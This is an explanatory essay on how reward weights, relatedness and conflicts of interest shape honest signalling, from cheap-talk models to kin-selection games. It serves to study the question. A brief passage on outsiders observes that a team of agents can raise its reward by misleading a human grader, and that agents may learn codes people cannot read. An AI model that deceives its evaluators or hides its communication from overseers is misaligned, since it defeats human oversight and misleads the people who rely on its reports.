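# Team-level versus individual reward and the honesty of learned agent communication

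## Honest signals and levels of reward

Animals, robots and computer programs that share a task or a territory often signal to one another. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A signal, or message, is an act that affects others through the information it conveys. A population of agents can develop a code of signals without a designer, through natural selection or training, as long as agents that coordinate better leave more copies or earn more reward.

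The code that agents learn depends on whose success is rewarded. An agent rewarded only for its own result may benefit from hiding a discovery or misdirecting the others. An agent rewarded for its team's result usually has no reason to do either. Economists and biologists studied this problem long before anyone could train neural networks to communicate. It now matters in practice because engineers train teams of language models (programs that read and write text) on one reward for the whole team. These models write to people as well as to each other, and a reward that keeps their messages to each other honest does not necessarily do the same for their messages to people.

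### The sender-receiver game

The standard model comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes its simplest form. The sender sees a randomly chosen state of the world and picks a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. In Lewis's version, both get the same payoff, 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

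The signals start out meaning nothing. If the two players settle on rules that always match the act to the state, they have what Lewis called a signalling system, which would work equally well if both reshuffled the signals in the same way. But they can also get stuck in what economists call a babbling equilibrium (*Signaling Games*, 2007), where the receiver does the same thing whatever it hears and the sender's signal is unrelated to the state. Neither can gain by changing alone, even though both would prefer a working code.

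Most of the messages in what follows are cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, list its three properties: a message costs nothing, commits the sender to nothing, and comes with no way for the receiver to check it. Between players with the same payoff this does no harm. Once payoffs diverge, the sender may gain by misleading, and a receiver that keeps getting misled does better to stop listening. (How much information survives a given conflict of interest is the subject of a famous model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.)

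Researchers in this field mostly train agents by reinforcement learning or artificial evolution. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an update rule makes the acts that preceded a high reward more probable. In artificial evolution, an experimenter scores many variants of a program, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats the process. In both, the consequences of behaviour change the sender's and the receiver's rules, and *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* extends this comparison to deliberate choice. In the basic equation of selection, a rule's share of the population grows in proportion to how far it outperforms the average. Skyrms points out that the same equation describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

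With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, almost every starting population evolves to a signalling system under that equation. If one state is much more likely than the other, babbling can survive, because a receiver that always chooses the act suited to the likely state already does fairly well. So agents whose payoffs fully agree may still fail to develop a signalling system.

### Four questions about a signal

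Suppose that each day food lies at one of two sites, left or right, with equal probability. The sender sees where it is, but the receiver doesn't and has time to visit only one site. The sender can sound a high note or a low note.

Is the note informative? That is, could a receiver who knew the sender's habits learn anything from it about what the sender knows? The usual measure is mutual information, which compares how often each state $s$ and message $m$ occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

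$$I(S;M)=\sum_{s,m} p(s,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,m)}{p(s)\,p(m)}$$

The unit is the bit, and one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the sender picks the wrong note with probability $f$, whichever site has the food, the sum shrinks to a formula that MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives for a noisy wire that flips some of its digits:

$$I = 1-\left[f\log_2\frac{1}{f}+(1-f)\log_2\frac{1}{1-f}\right]$$

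A sender that always plays high for left and low for right conveys 1 bit, which is all the information there is. If it sends the wrong signal on a fraction $f=0.1$ of days, it conveys only 0.53 bits, because the receiver can't tell which days those are. At $f=0.5$ the sender is babbling, meaning its signals are unrelated to the correct site, and it conveys 0 bits. Above $f=0.5$ the information rises again, reaching 1 bit when the sender is wrong every day, because a receiver that has learned the pattern can go to the other site.

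A signal can be true or false only where messages have an established meaning. In a code that two players invented, a high note means "left" only because the sender plays it when the food is on the left. A sender that always plays it when the food is on the right is using the opposite code, not lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) proves more generally that in cheap talk, relabelling all the messages and changing the receiver's rule to match produces another equilibrium with the same acts in the same states. Sobel defines a message as a lie if its accepted meaning is that the state belongs to a certain set and the actual state is not in that set, regardless of what the receiver believes or does.

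Language models start with the established meanings of a human language such as English, but agents that invent a code have to build up its meanings themselves. Suppose our pair has used the high note for "left" for a thousand days, and then the sender starts playing it for "right" while the receiver still follows the old rule. This is a lie, or close to one, and it works until the receiver relearns the code. After that, the sender is again conveying 1 bit, but in a different code.

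Zack M. Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes a harder case, in which someone says "dog" and points at a dog four times out of five, and at a tree the fifth time. We can't tell from the frequencies alone whether the word means "dog, probably" or means "dog" and the speaker occasionally lies. Davis favours a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett to define a signal's meaning by its use in situations where sender and receiver want the same thing, and to judge its other uses against that meaning. This seems a workable rule for invented codes, provided such situations exist.

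The other two questions are whether the receiver acts on the signal and whether the sender withholds anything. Suppose a snake is equally likely to be at either of the two sites, regardless of where the food is, and the sender can see it. The sender now has 2 bits of information, one about the food and one about the snake. If it reports the food correctly and never mentions the snake, its signal is informative, truthful and may well be acted on, but the sender has withheld half of what it knows. Sobel would call such a message true but not the whole truth. *Communication and Common Interest* likewise treats refusing to share and lying as separate problems.

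From here on, an honest signal means one that is informative and, where messages have an established meaning, truthful. A signal is honest towards a particular receiver, and it can still omit relevant information, such as the presence of a snake.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that messages can come to carry information that no agent uses, and that the usual measurements do not detect this.

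Two neural networks played very short games in which their interests only partly overlapped. In each round, both saw a newly drawn table of payoffs, sent each other one symbol that had no direct effect on the payoffs, and then acted at the same time. Each network learned from its own payoff. After training, each network's symbols were correlated with its next action. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between a network's message and its own next action, was 0.20 in games with two actions per player, compared with almost zero for random messages. Anyone reading the logs would have concluded that the networks were announcing their moves.

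Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs of networks, replacing every message with a random symbol before the other network received it. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, and average payoffs were nearly the same, at 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. Messages still correlated with acts because each network computed both from the same internal layers. Training had led those layers to sort situations by the best act, and this sorting carried over to the message output. When the researchers used separate networks for acts and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

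Lowe and colleagues also tested the receivers directly by changing the incoming message within a fixed game and checking whether the receiver's choice probabilities changed. They barely changed in 89% of games with two acts per player and 99.9% of games with eight. Part of the reason is that a network could predict its partner's act about as well from the payoff table alone, so the message added little. Neither player had private information to report, which makes ineffective messages more likely in this game, and Lowe and colleagues do not say that the problem is common elsewhere.

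Two tests follow from this. One, for positive signalling, is whether a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The other, for positive listening, is whether a receiver behaves differently when someone changes only the message. A code in use should pass both. Cutting the channel in a trained team is a poor substitute, since neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, and a drop in performance may only show that silence was unfamiliar. A fairer comparison trains one team with the channel and another without it from the beginning.

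### Whose payoff counts

Nearly all the reward schemes in this field are versions of one formula. Let $\pi_j$ be agent $j$'s own payoff, such as the food it eats or the points it scores. The reward that trains agent $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

where the reward weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much of $j$'s payoff counts for $i$. One can picture the weights as arrows of different thickness between all the agents, the general case that *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes as a weighted graph. Here is how the common schemes fill in the weights for a team of $n$ agents.

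| Reward scheme | Weight on own payoff | Weight on each teammate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | 0 |
| Team, as a sum | 1 | 1 |
| Team, as an average | 1/n | 1/n |
| Mixed, own payoff plus a share of others' | 1 | w |
| Mixed, by exchange | s | (1 − s)/(n − 1) |
| Mixed, by "team spirit" | 1 − τ + τ/n | τ/n |

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) uses the reward schemes in the first two rows for a pair of bargaining agents, and *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the one in the fourth. The exchange scheme comes from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so $s=1/n$ gives team reward. The last row is the scheme OpenAI used for a team of five programs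 that play the video game Dota 2, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). More recently, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also varies the level of reward, changing a team-reward weight from 0 to 1 for language models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Half selfish" can mean different things under team spirit and the exchange scheme. Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its best actions, so what matters is the ratio of the weight on a teammate's payoff to the weight on its own. In a team of five, a team spirit of 0.5 puts a weight of 0.6 on an agent's own payoff and 0.1 on each teammate's, a ratio of one to six. An agent that keeps half of its own payoff under the exchange scheme has a ratio of one to four.

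To see a weight at work, go back to the two sites. Let the site with food hold twelve units, of which one agent alone can eat eight. A sender that keeps quiet eats eight and its partner gets nothing; if it signals, each eats six. Under individual reward the signal costs the sender two units. With weight $w$ on the partner's payoff the comparison is between 8 and $6+6w$, so signalling pays once $w$ exceeds one third. (Among animals, relatedness plays a similar part to $w$.)

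Some team rewards do not fit the formula. *s^3* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, gives every member the same reward if at least one of them reaches the right answer, minus a penalty of up to a quarter for the text the team generated. A second correct answer adds nothing, so this reward cannot be written as a fixed weighted sum of individual successes. This was deliberate, because a sum would give larger teams more reward just for their size, and an average would reward each model for being right itself, which encourages the models to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

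Population-level selection departs from the formula in another way, because it changes what gets copied without specifying each agent's reward. The experimenter scores a whole group, keeps or discards it, and copies the members of a successful group together. An agent that gave its food away and starved therefore leaves as many descendants as a well-fed member of the same group. This holds only when selection acts purely between groups. If the experimenter also selects the best-fed individuals within each group, a member that keeps quiet about food can still outbreed those that share.

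Choosing whether to reward agents for individual or team results is also separate from how the learning procedure divides credit for those results. OpenAI wanted its Dota programs to play for the team, with a "team spirit" of 1, but got clearer learning by setting it lower early in training. At 1, each of the five programs receives the team's average reward, which makes it hard for a program to learn whether its own fights went well. Willis and colleagues mention that a team reward can produce "lazy" agents for the same reason, since an idle member receives the same reward as a busy one. Credit is especially hard to assign to messages, because a message brings no reward until another agent acts on it, perhaps much later and perhaps badly. A team with a shared reward can therefore fail to learn to communicate even when its incentives favor honesty, so uninformative messages are not necessarily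 the fault of the incentive.

### Teammates, rivals and outsiders

The weights also show that an agent's honesty can depend on who receives its message. A sender has a positive weight towards a teammate, so sharing good information usually raises its own reward, but its weight towards a rival is zero or negative. In a simulated battle in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025), every Blue agent receives the same reward, which rises as more of the Blue team reaches a target alive, and the Red team receives the negative of that reward. A Blue agent trained this way has good reason to inform its teammates but none to inform Red. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* adds that if a sender gains whenever the receiver guesses badly, it will break up any pattern the receiver learns to use, so no code forms between them.

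People outside the team, such as the user who reads its report or the engineer who checks its logs, usually have no payoff in the sum. Their weight is zero, which by itself gives the team no reason to inform or mislead them. But their beliefs can still affect the payoffs that are in the sum. If a person grades the report, the team gains when that person thinks the work is good, whether or not it is. Misleading the grader can then increase the team's reward, even though nobody intended to make the grader a rival.

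An outsider who sees only the messages between teammates may not be able to interpret them. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that trained agents often communicate successfully in very opaque codes, because the reward depends only on the code being good enough for the task. The high note may carry a full bit of information for the receiver that learned it and none for a person listening in.

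## How a stake in the other's payoff makes signals honest, 1964 to 1998

Senders and receivers usually agree about some things and disagree about others. Wolitzky recounts in *Lecture 4* (2024) that Thomas Schelling had contrasted talk between partners with talk between opponents by 1960, and that thinking about the cases in between led to the standard model of cheap talk, which Sobel and Crawford (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Biologists came to the same kind of case by asking why a parent bird should believe a begging chick, when a chick that isn't very hungry would also like the food. In both fields, whether the receiver should believe the sender turned out to depend largely on how much of the receiver's payoff the sender counts as its own.

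### A biased adviser

Suppose a sales manager knows next month's demand for a product and the factory doesn't. Demand is a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager sends a costless message and the factory then picks an output $a$. The factory wants output to match demand. The manager hates running out of stock and wants a little more, $\omega+b$, where $b$ is the bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the output and its own ideal:

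$$U_R=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

If $b=0.12$ and the factory believed exact figures, the manager would add 0.12 to each one. A factory that noticed would subtract 0.12, the manager would then have to add 0.24 to get the result it wanted, and so on. So exact figures can't be an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which neither side can do better by changing only its own rule.

A vaguer report can be. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals, or cells, and in effect reports only which cell the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a faulty step in the proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem itself stands.)

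We can work out where the cells begin and end. Call the boundaries $t_0=0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. When the factory hears that demand is in a certain cell, its best output is the midpoint of that cell. Now consider a manager who sees demand exactly on the boundary $t_j$ and so wants an output of $t_j+b$. If the midpoint of one neighbouring cell were closer to this ideal than the midpoint of the other, a manager just across the boundary would prefer the closer midpoint too, and would name the wrong cell to get it. To prevent this, the ideal has to lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

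$$t_j+b=\frac12\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$$

Each cell is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. This makes sense because a report of low demand goes against the manager's interest, so the factory can interpret it fairly precisely, whereas a report of high demand is what a manager with this bias would like the factory to believe.

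The cells must add up to 1, which fixes the length of the first one:

$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

An equilibrium with $N$ cells exists only if this length is positive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest number of cells that passes the test, where the half-brackets mean rounding up:

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil -\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil$$

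With a bias of $b=0.12$, there are two cells, one from 0 to 0.26 and the other from 0.26 to 1. The factory produces 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary the manager wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. With a bias of 0.01 there can be seven cells. With a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one, so the message conveys nothing.

On average, the manager does not benefit from its bias. In the two-cell equilibrium, the factory's average loss is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing useful and 0 if it knows demand exactly. The manager's average loss is always the factory's loss plus $b^2$, which is 0.0144 here, because the factory allows for the bias and ends up right on average. The manager would therefore be better off if it could commit to reporting exact figures. But cheap talk is not binding, and once the manager has seen a particular figure, it gains by reporting a slightly higher one.

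A manager who says "demand is above 0.26" when demand is 0.4 tells the truth but leaves out most of what they know. In this model, a moderate conflict of interest leads to vague messages rather than successful lies.

That result depends partly on letting demand take any value. Wolitzky works through a version with only four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. With a bias of 3/16, full honesty fails because a sender in state 0 that claims ¼ gets an output 1/16 from its ideal, while telling the truth would leave the output 3/16 away. With our bias of 0.12, however, the truth puts the output 0.12 from the ideal and the smallest available lie puts it 0.13 away, so full honesty is an equilibrium. A finer grid of states would allow smaller lies and bring the vagueness back.

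### Sharing the reward

Now reward the manager partly for the factory's result. Let it give weight $w$ to the factory's payoff and $1-w$ to its own. The two weights add up to one, as in the exchange scheme described earlier, so for a pair of agents $w=\tfrac12$ is a team reward. The manager's reward becomes

$$-(1-w)(a-\omega-b)^2-w(a-\omega)^2=-\bigl(a-\omega-(1-w)b\bigr)^2-w(1-w)b^2$$

The last term is the same whatever anyone does, so it doesn't affect behaviour. The rest is the payoff of a sender whose bias has shrunk from $b$ to $(1-w)b$.

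If the factory gives the same weight to the manager's payoff, its own ideal output rises from $\omega$ to $\omega+wb$. The gap between the two ideals is then

$$(1-w)b-wb=(1-2w)b$$

and this gap takes the place of the bias in all the formulas above. (The factory needs to be free to produce slightly more than 1.) The gap disappears at $w=\tfrac12$. Above that it opens again in the other direction, since each side now cares more about the other's payoff than about its own.

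The table shows the results for an original bias of 0.12. The information column gives the mutual information between demand and the message in the most informative equilibrium.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Gap between ideals | Most cells possible | Information in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.12 | 2 | 0.83 bits |
| ⅓ for the sender only | 0.08 | 3 | 1.01 bits |
| ⅓ for both | 0.04 | 4 | 1.53 bits |
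| ½ for both | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The number of cells is a slightly misleading measure. When only the sender shares, the new third cell is just 0.013 wide, so the sender uses it about once in 75 months. The number of bits is a better measure, and it rises more gently. Full revelation is possible in this game only when the two sides agree exactly. With both weights at 0.49, the gap is only 0.0024, yet the sender can distinguish at most 14 levels of demand.

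*Communication and Common Interest* examined how far the lesson extends beyond squared losses and a single number. It sampled 1,500 games with three states, three acts and random payoffs at each level of common interest, measured by how similarly the two players ranked the acts. It then searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depended on the state, which can only happen if the receiver uses an informative signal. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest.

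In a few games, an informative equilibrium existed even though the players ranked the acts in exactly opposite order in every state. In one example built on this pattern, the acts carried 0.67 bits of information about the state out of a possible 1.58. The example relies on an act that both players rank second but like nearly as much as their favourite, and on a signal ambiguous enough to make it risky for the receiver to choose its own favourite. These equilibria tend to be fragile. Opposite rankings are also a weaker condition than a strictly zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky notes that in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

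Signals can also be informative without any shared reward in more ordinary settings. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer takes. Each good's value to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1, known only to the seller, and the buyer's alternative to buying is worth another random number in that range. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a value of ½ and buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects a value of ⅔ from it and buys two-thirds of the time. General praise for the goods would be uninformative, but the buyer can believe the comparison because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong good.

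### Babbling survives full agreement

A shared reward makes honest signals possible but doesn't guarantee them, because babbling remains an equilibrium for every value of $w$, including ½. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes it trivial to find some equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, but finding a good one can be hard. The paper proves that even deciding whether the receiver can do better than under babbling is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Finding the sender's best equilibrium is easy when there are few states or only two acts.

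Economists have looked for reasons why sensible players would avoid babbling. Wolitzky describes one by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, which considers a sender that sees the lowest possible state, zero. Everyone knows the sender wants the receiver to aim high, so the receiver ought to believe a report of zero. An equilibrium is suspect if the sender would like to reveal that the state is zero but can't. With a bias of 0.12, the sender in state 0 wants an output of 0.12. Babbling leads to 0.5, so the sender would much rather reveal the state and get 0, and babbling fails the test. In the two-cell equilibrium, the same sender already gets 0.13, almost exactly what it wants, so it has no reason to reveal the state. With squared losses and a uniform state, only the equilibrium with the most cells passes.

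The same three economists also showed that a little honesty can narrow the set of equilibria when messages have literal meanings. One version adds a small chance that the sender reports the true number regardless of incentives and a small chance that the receiver takes the message at face value. Another adds a small penalty for lying. If higher states also bring higher messages and higher messages bring higher actions, either version leaves only equilibria that pass the test. Agents that invent a code from nothing start without literal meanings, so neither version applies to them.

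All of this concerns players already at an equilibrium, which learners may not reach. In this game, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Advantage* that a biased learning sender keeps changing its code, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models reveal much more than the equilibrium allows.

### Teams and free riders

Economists had a theory of complete agreement before they had one of partial conflict. Marschak and Radner (1958) were developing the theory of agreement in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. They define a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Nobody in such a team has a motive to lie. The theory is about who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules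 the members should follow.

Members of a team can therefore stay silent because information isn't worth passing on. In the earlier example of the two food sites, the pair eats twelve units if the sender signals and eight if it doesn't, so the signal is worth four units to them. If calling out loses the pair five units, say because it attracts a competitor, a perfectly loyal sender keeps quiet.

Real organisations aren't teams in this sense. Theodore Groves observed that employees far down the hierarchy of a large organisation may pursue quite different goals from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders can't monitor them. Partly shared goals are more realistic, and Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek modelled them in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). The firm in their model has two divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in their own division's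 market, and each division does best when its decision suits its market and fits the other division's decision. Managers care about a weighted sum of the two divisions' profits, as they would if their pay depended partly on the other division's results.

Unless managers give equal weight to both divisions' profits, they exaggerate how unusual their own market is, because each wants others to adapt to it. The firm can let the managers talk to each other and make their own decisions, or have them report to a headquarters that decides for both. Alonso and colleagues found that when coordination matters more, managers reveal more to each other but less to headquarters. Headquarters still learns at least as much from a manager as the other manager does, but its advantage shrinks. As a result, if the managers' incentives are similar enough, leaving the decisions to them is better no matter how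 much coordination matters.

Sharing profits also has a well-known drawback, free riding, where members do too little because the others get most of the benefit. Holmstrom (1982) studied it in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose two partners split their profit equally, and an hour of work by either one adds 10 to the profit but takes effort that the partner values at 6. The hour is worth working, but the partner who works it would receive only 5, and so doesn't work it. As Rasmusen (1987) summarises the theorem, no contract that pays out all of the team's output to its members can get them to put in the efficient amount of effort. For the right incentive, each partner would have to receive the full 10 from an extra hour, but the hour adds only 10 for both of them to share.

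The argument also holds when the team splits output unequally. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes the contract as a list of payments $s_i(x)$, one for each member, which depend only on total output $x$ and always add up to $x$. Under any such contract, an extra unit of output raises the members' combined pay by one unit. Holmström's solution is to add an outsider, so that the members' pay no longer has to add up to output. For example, the outsider can pay the members everything if output reaches the efficient level and keep it all if output falls short.

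How much of this carries over to rewards for trained agents? A firm can only divide its profit, but a designer can copy a reward, giving every agent the full team total as a number in its training signal. And if effort itself counts in the team's total, each agent weighs its costs and benefits in the right proportion, whether its reward is the sum or the average. Free riding in Holmström's sense needs a cost that falls on one agent and stays out of the shared sum. (The idle teammates described earlier come from the difficulty of assigning credit.)

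Such private costs affect communication mostly before the message is sent. A manager with $w=\tfrac12$ has no reason to misreport demand. But if learning what demand is costs the manager 6 and brings the firm 10, of which the manager receives 5, the manager won't do it and will send reports that are honest but not well informed.

### Hamilton's rule and the water bottle

Nobody sets reward weights for animals, but evolution has produced something very similar. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping others at one's own expense. A relative is likelier than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can therefore spread through the copies it saves in them. With $r$ for relatedness, helping spreads if

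$$r\times\text{benefit to the relative}>\text{cost to the helper}$$

Relatedness, $r$, is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings and 1 for clones. A biologist can treat an animal as if it maximised its own fitness plus $r$ times its relative's, a sum called inclusive fitness.

John Maynard Smith applied this to signals in 1991 with a game named after the poet Sir Philip Sidney. According to the story, Sidney lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water to another wounded soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith explains that natural selection would not favor doing this for a stranger. So he borrowed from Hamilton and made the soldier Sidney's brother in the game.

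In the game, a donor holds one bottle of water. The signaller is either needy or healthy, and only the signaller knows which. It can send a signal that costs it $c$, and the donor then decides whether to hand over the bottle. Let a needy signaller lose 1 without the water, which means certain death. A healthy one loses 0.08. The donor loses 0.2 by giving the bottle away. An honest code, in which only a needy signaller asks and the donor gives only when asked, requires the following:

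- The donor must want to help a needy relative, so $r\times1>0.2$. It must also prefer to keep the water from a healthy one, so $r\times0.08<0.2$, which is always true here.
- A healthy signaller must not want to ask. Asking would gain it 0.08, but cost it $c$ and also $r\times0.2$, its share in the donor's loss. So $c+0.2r$ has to be at least 0.08.
- A needy signaller must want to ask, so $c+0.2r<1$.

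These are the conditions that Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, derive for any values of the losses. With our values, the outcome depends on relatedness in this way:

| Relatedness | What a dying relative's life is worth to the donor | Healthy signaller's net gain from a free false plea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.5 | −0.02 | Honest signals can be free |
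| ¼ | 0.25 | 0.03 | The signal must cost at least 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | The donor never gives |

At $r=\tfrac12$, a false plea gains the signaller 0.08 and loses its brother 0.2, which the signaller counts as 0.1, so lying doesn't benefit the signaller even if signalling carries no penalty. At $r=\tfrac14$, the brother's loss counts for only 0.05, so a healthy signaller would lie unless signalling carried a penalty of at least 0.03. At $r=0.1$, the signal can't change the outcome, since the donor would keep the water even if it knew for certain that the signaller was dying. In this example, honesty requires a penalty on signalling only when $r$ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

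Maynard Smith had set out to give a simple illustration of costly signals. The finding that some reliable signals could be free "sort of fell out of the model", in his words. The signaller often gains from asking in just those cases where the donor gains from giving.

### When honesty has a price

Maynard Smith was illustrating the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s and which holds that signals between parties in conflict have to be costly to be reliable. Other biologists doubted it until mathematical models around 1990, including one by Alan Grafen, showed that it could work. The case of $r=\tfrac14$ above is an example, because a plea that costs 0.03 is not worth making for a healthy signaller but is well worth making for a dying one.

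But honest signalling can reduce fitness by more than the information is worth. Bergstrom and Lachmann noticed that the smallest loss that keeps signals honest depends only on what a healthy liar would gain, whereas the value of the signal depends on how common potential liars are. Suppose that half-siblings play our game and that the signaller is needy 98% of the time. The donor should then hand over the water without waiting for a signal. Honest signalling would let the donor keep the water the other 2% of the time, but every needy signaller would lose 0.03 by signalling. Once established, honest signalling is stable, even though it lowers the donor's inclusive fitness by about 0.004 per game and the signaller's by about 0.03, compared with giving without a signal.

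Both players normally do worse with costly signals than with none in Rufus Johnstone and Grafen's version of the game, where need varies continuously and the donor's condition also varies. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculated that this happens whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, a range that includes full siblings as well as parents and their young.

A year later, Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* showed that honest signals without any cost are possible in the Sidney game under very general conditions, and that all participants do better with them than with the alternatives studied before. This helped reconcile signalling theory with the observation that begging seems to take nestling birds little energy, which had led some researchers to conclude that the theory might not apply to them.

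Free signals can work even when the two sides disagree about some cases, as a small change to our example shows. Suppose the signaller's loss without water is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, while the donor's loss stays at 0.2 and relatedness at ½. The signaller wants the water whenever its own loss is more than 0.1, which is half of 0.2. The donor would like to give it only when the signaller's loss exceeds 0.4, since it counts that loss at half. They therefore disagree when the loss is between 0.1 and 0.4. If asking is free, every signaller with a loss above 0.1 asks. The average loss among those who ask is 0.55, which the donor counts as 0.275. That's more than 0.2, so it gives. Neither side gains by changing what it does, and the donor learns from a request that the loss is above 0.1, though not how far above. With half-siblings, a free request would fail because the donor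 would count the average loss of those who ask as only 0.13.

As with the sales manager, different states share one message so that the receiver still finds it worth acting on. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, point out that most earlier models covered only equilibria where every type of signaller sends its own signal. The Sidney game also has many equilibria in which several types share a signal.

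Later theory further weakened the link between honesty and cost. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* derives the general result that the cost honest signallers incur at equilibrium does not affect whether communication is stable, and that this cost can be zero or negative. Our half-siblings fit this result because the condition that keeps them honest applies to a healthy signaller considering a false plea. If begging cost healthy signallers 0.03 and needy ones nothing, the code would be just as stable, and no honest signaller would incur a cost.

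Players may not reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the Sidney game with inclusive fitness as their reward. Over most of the range of payoffs, the learners settled on a donor that gives and a beneficiary that doesn't signal. The paper concludes that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling. That seems too strong, because in the runs reported the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal. The experiment does show that a large enough stake can lead a donor to give without any communication, an outcome the paper says the original derivation overlooked.

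### Relatedness and reward weight

Inclusive fitness has the same form as a mixed reward: one's own payoff plus a fraction of another's. To compare it with the weights in the manager's example, which add up to one, we only need to match the ratios:

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=r\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

Full siblings correspond to $w=\tfrac13$, half-siblings to $w=\tfrac15$ and clones to $w=\tfrac12$. With the full-sibling weight, the gap of 0.12 between the sales manager's ideal and the factory's would shrink to 0.04, and they could use four cells. With the half-sibling weight, they could use three. They could report exact figures only with the clone weight, which is in effect a team reward.

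Full siblings can be completely honest about water but only roughly honest about demand because the two cases allow different lies. A signaller that is either needy or healthy has only one possible lie, and it's a big one that causes the brother a large loss. A manager can shade a forecast very slightly. Deterring a large lie takes a much smaller stake than deterring a small one, which is also why the bias of 0.12 did no harm when demand had only four levels.

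Bergstrom and Lachmann remark that the two players in the Sidney game need a common interest but don't have to be genetically related. A mated pair, for example, has a common interest when each partner has a stake in the other's survival. The fraction $r$ could come from kinship, a shared nest or a contract.

### Relatives who compete for the same places

$r$ is less dependable than $w$ in one respect. A designer who writes $w$ into a reward fixes the agent's stake in its partner's payoff. Relatedness fixes that stake only if the population at large bears the loss when a relative succeeds, and often other relatives bear it instead.

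*Kin Selection in the RNA World* describes the problem for self-copying molecules. If they don't drift far, their neighbours are relatives, which should favour cooperation. But they compete with those same relatives for building blocks and space, so an extra copy produced through cooperation may push out another relative. If the molecules cooperate locally and then scatter to compete more widely, the extra copies displace strangers instead.

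We can put this into Hamilton's rule. Suppose an act costs the helper $C$ offspring and gains its relative $B$, and the neighbourhood has a fixed number of places. The $B-C$ extra offspring then displace the same number of neighbours. Let the helper's average relatedness to those neighbours be $\bar r$. The act spreads if

$$rB-C-\bar r\,(B-C)>0$$

which we can rewrite as Hamilton's rule with a corrected relatedness:

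$$\frac{r-\bar r}{1-\bar r}\,B>C$$

Helping depends on effective relatedness, which is how much more closely the helper is related to the one it helps than to those who lose out. Full siblings in a neighbourhood where average relatedness is ¼ have an effective relatedness of ⅓ rather than ½. In the water-bottle game, honest signals are then no longer free and must cost at least 0.013. If everyone in the neighbourhood is a full sibling, effective relatedness is 0 and the donor keeps its water.

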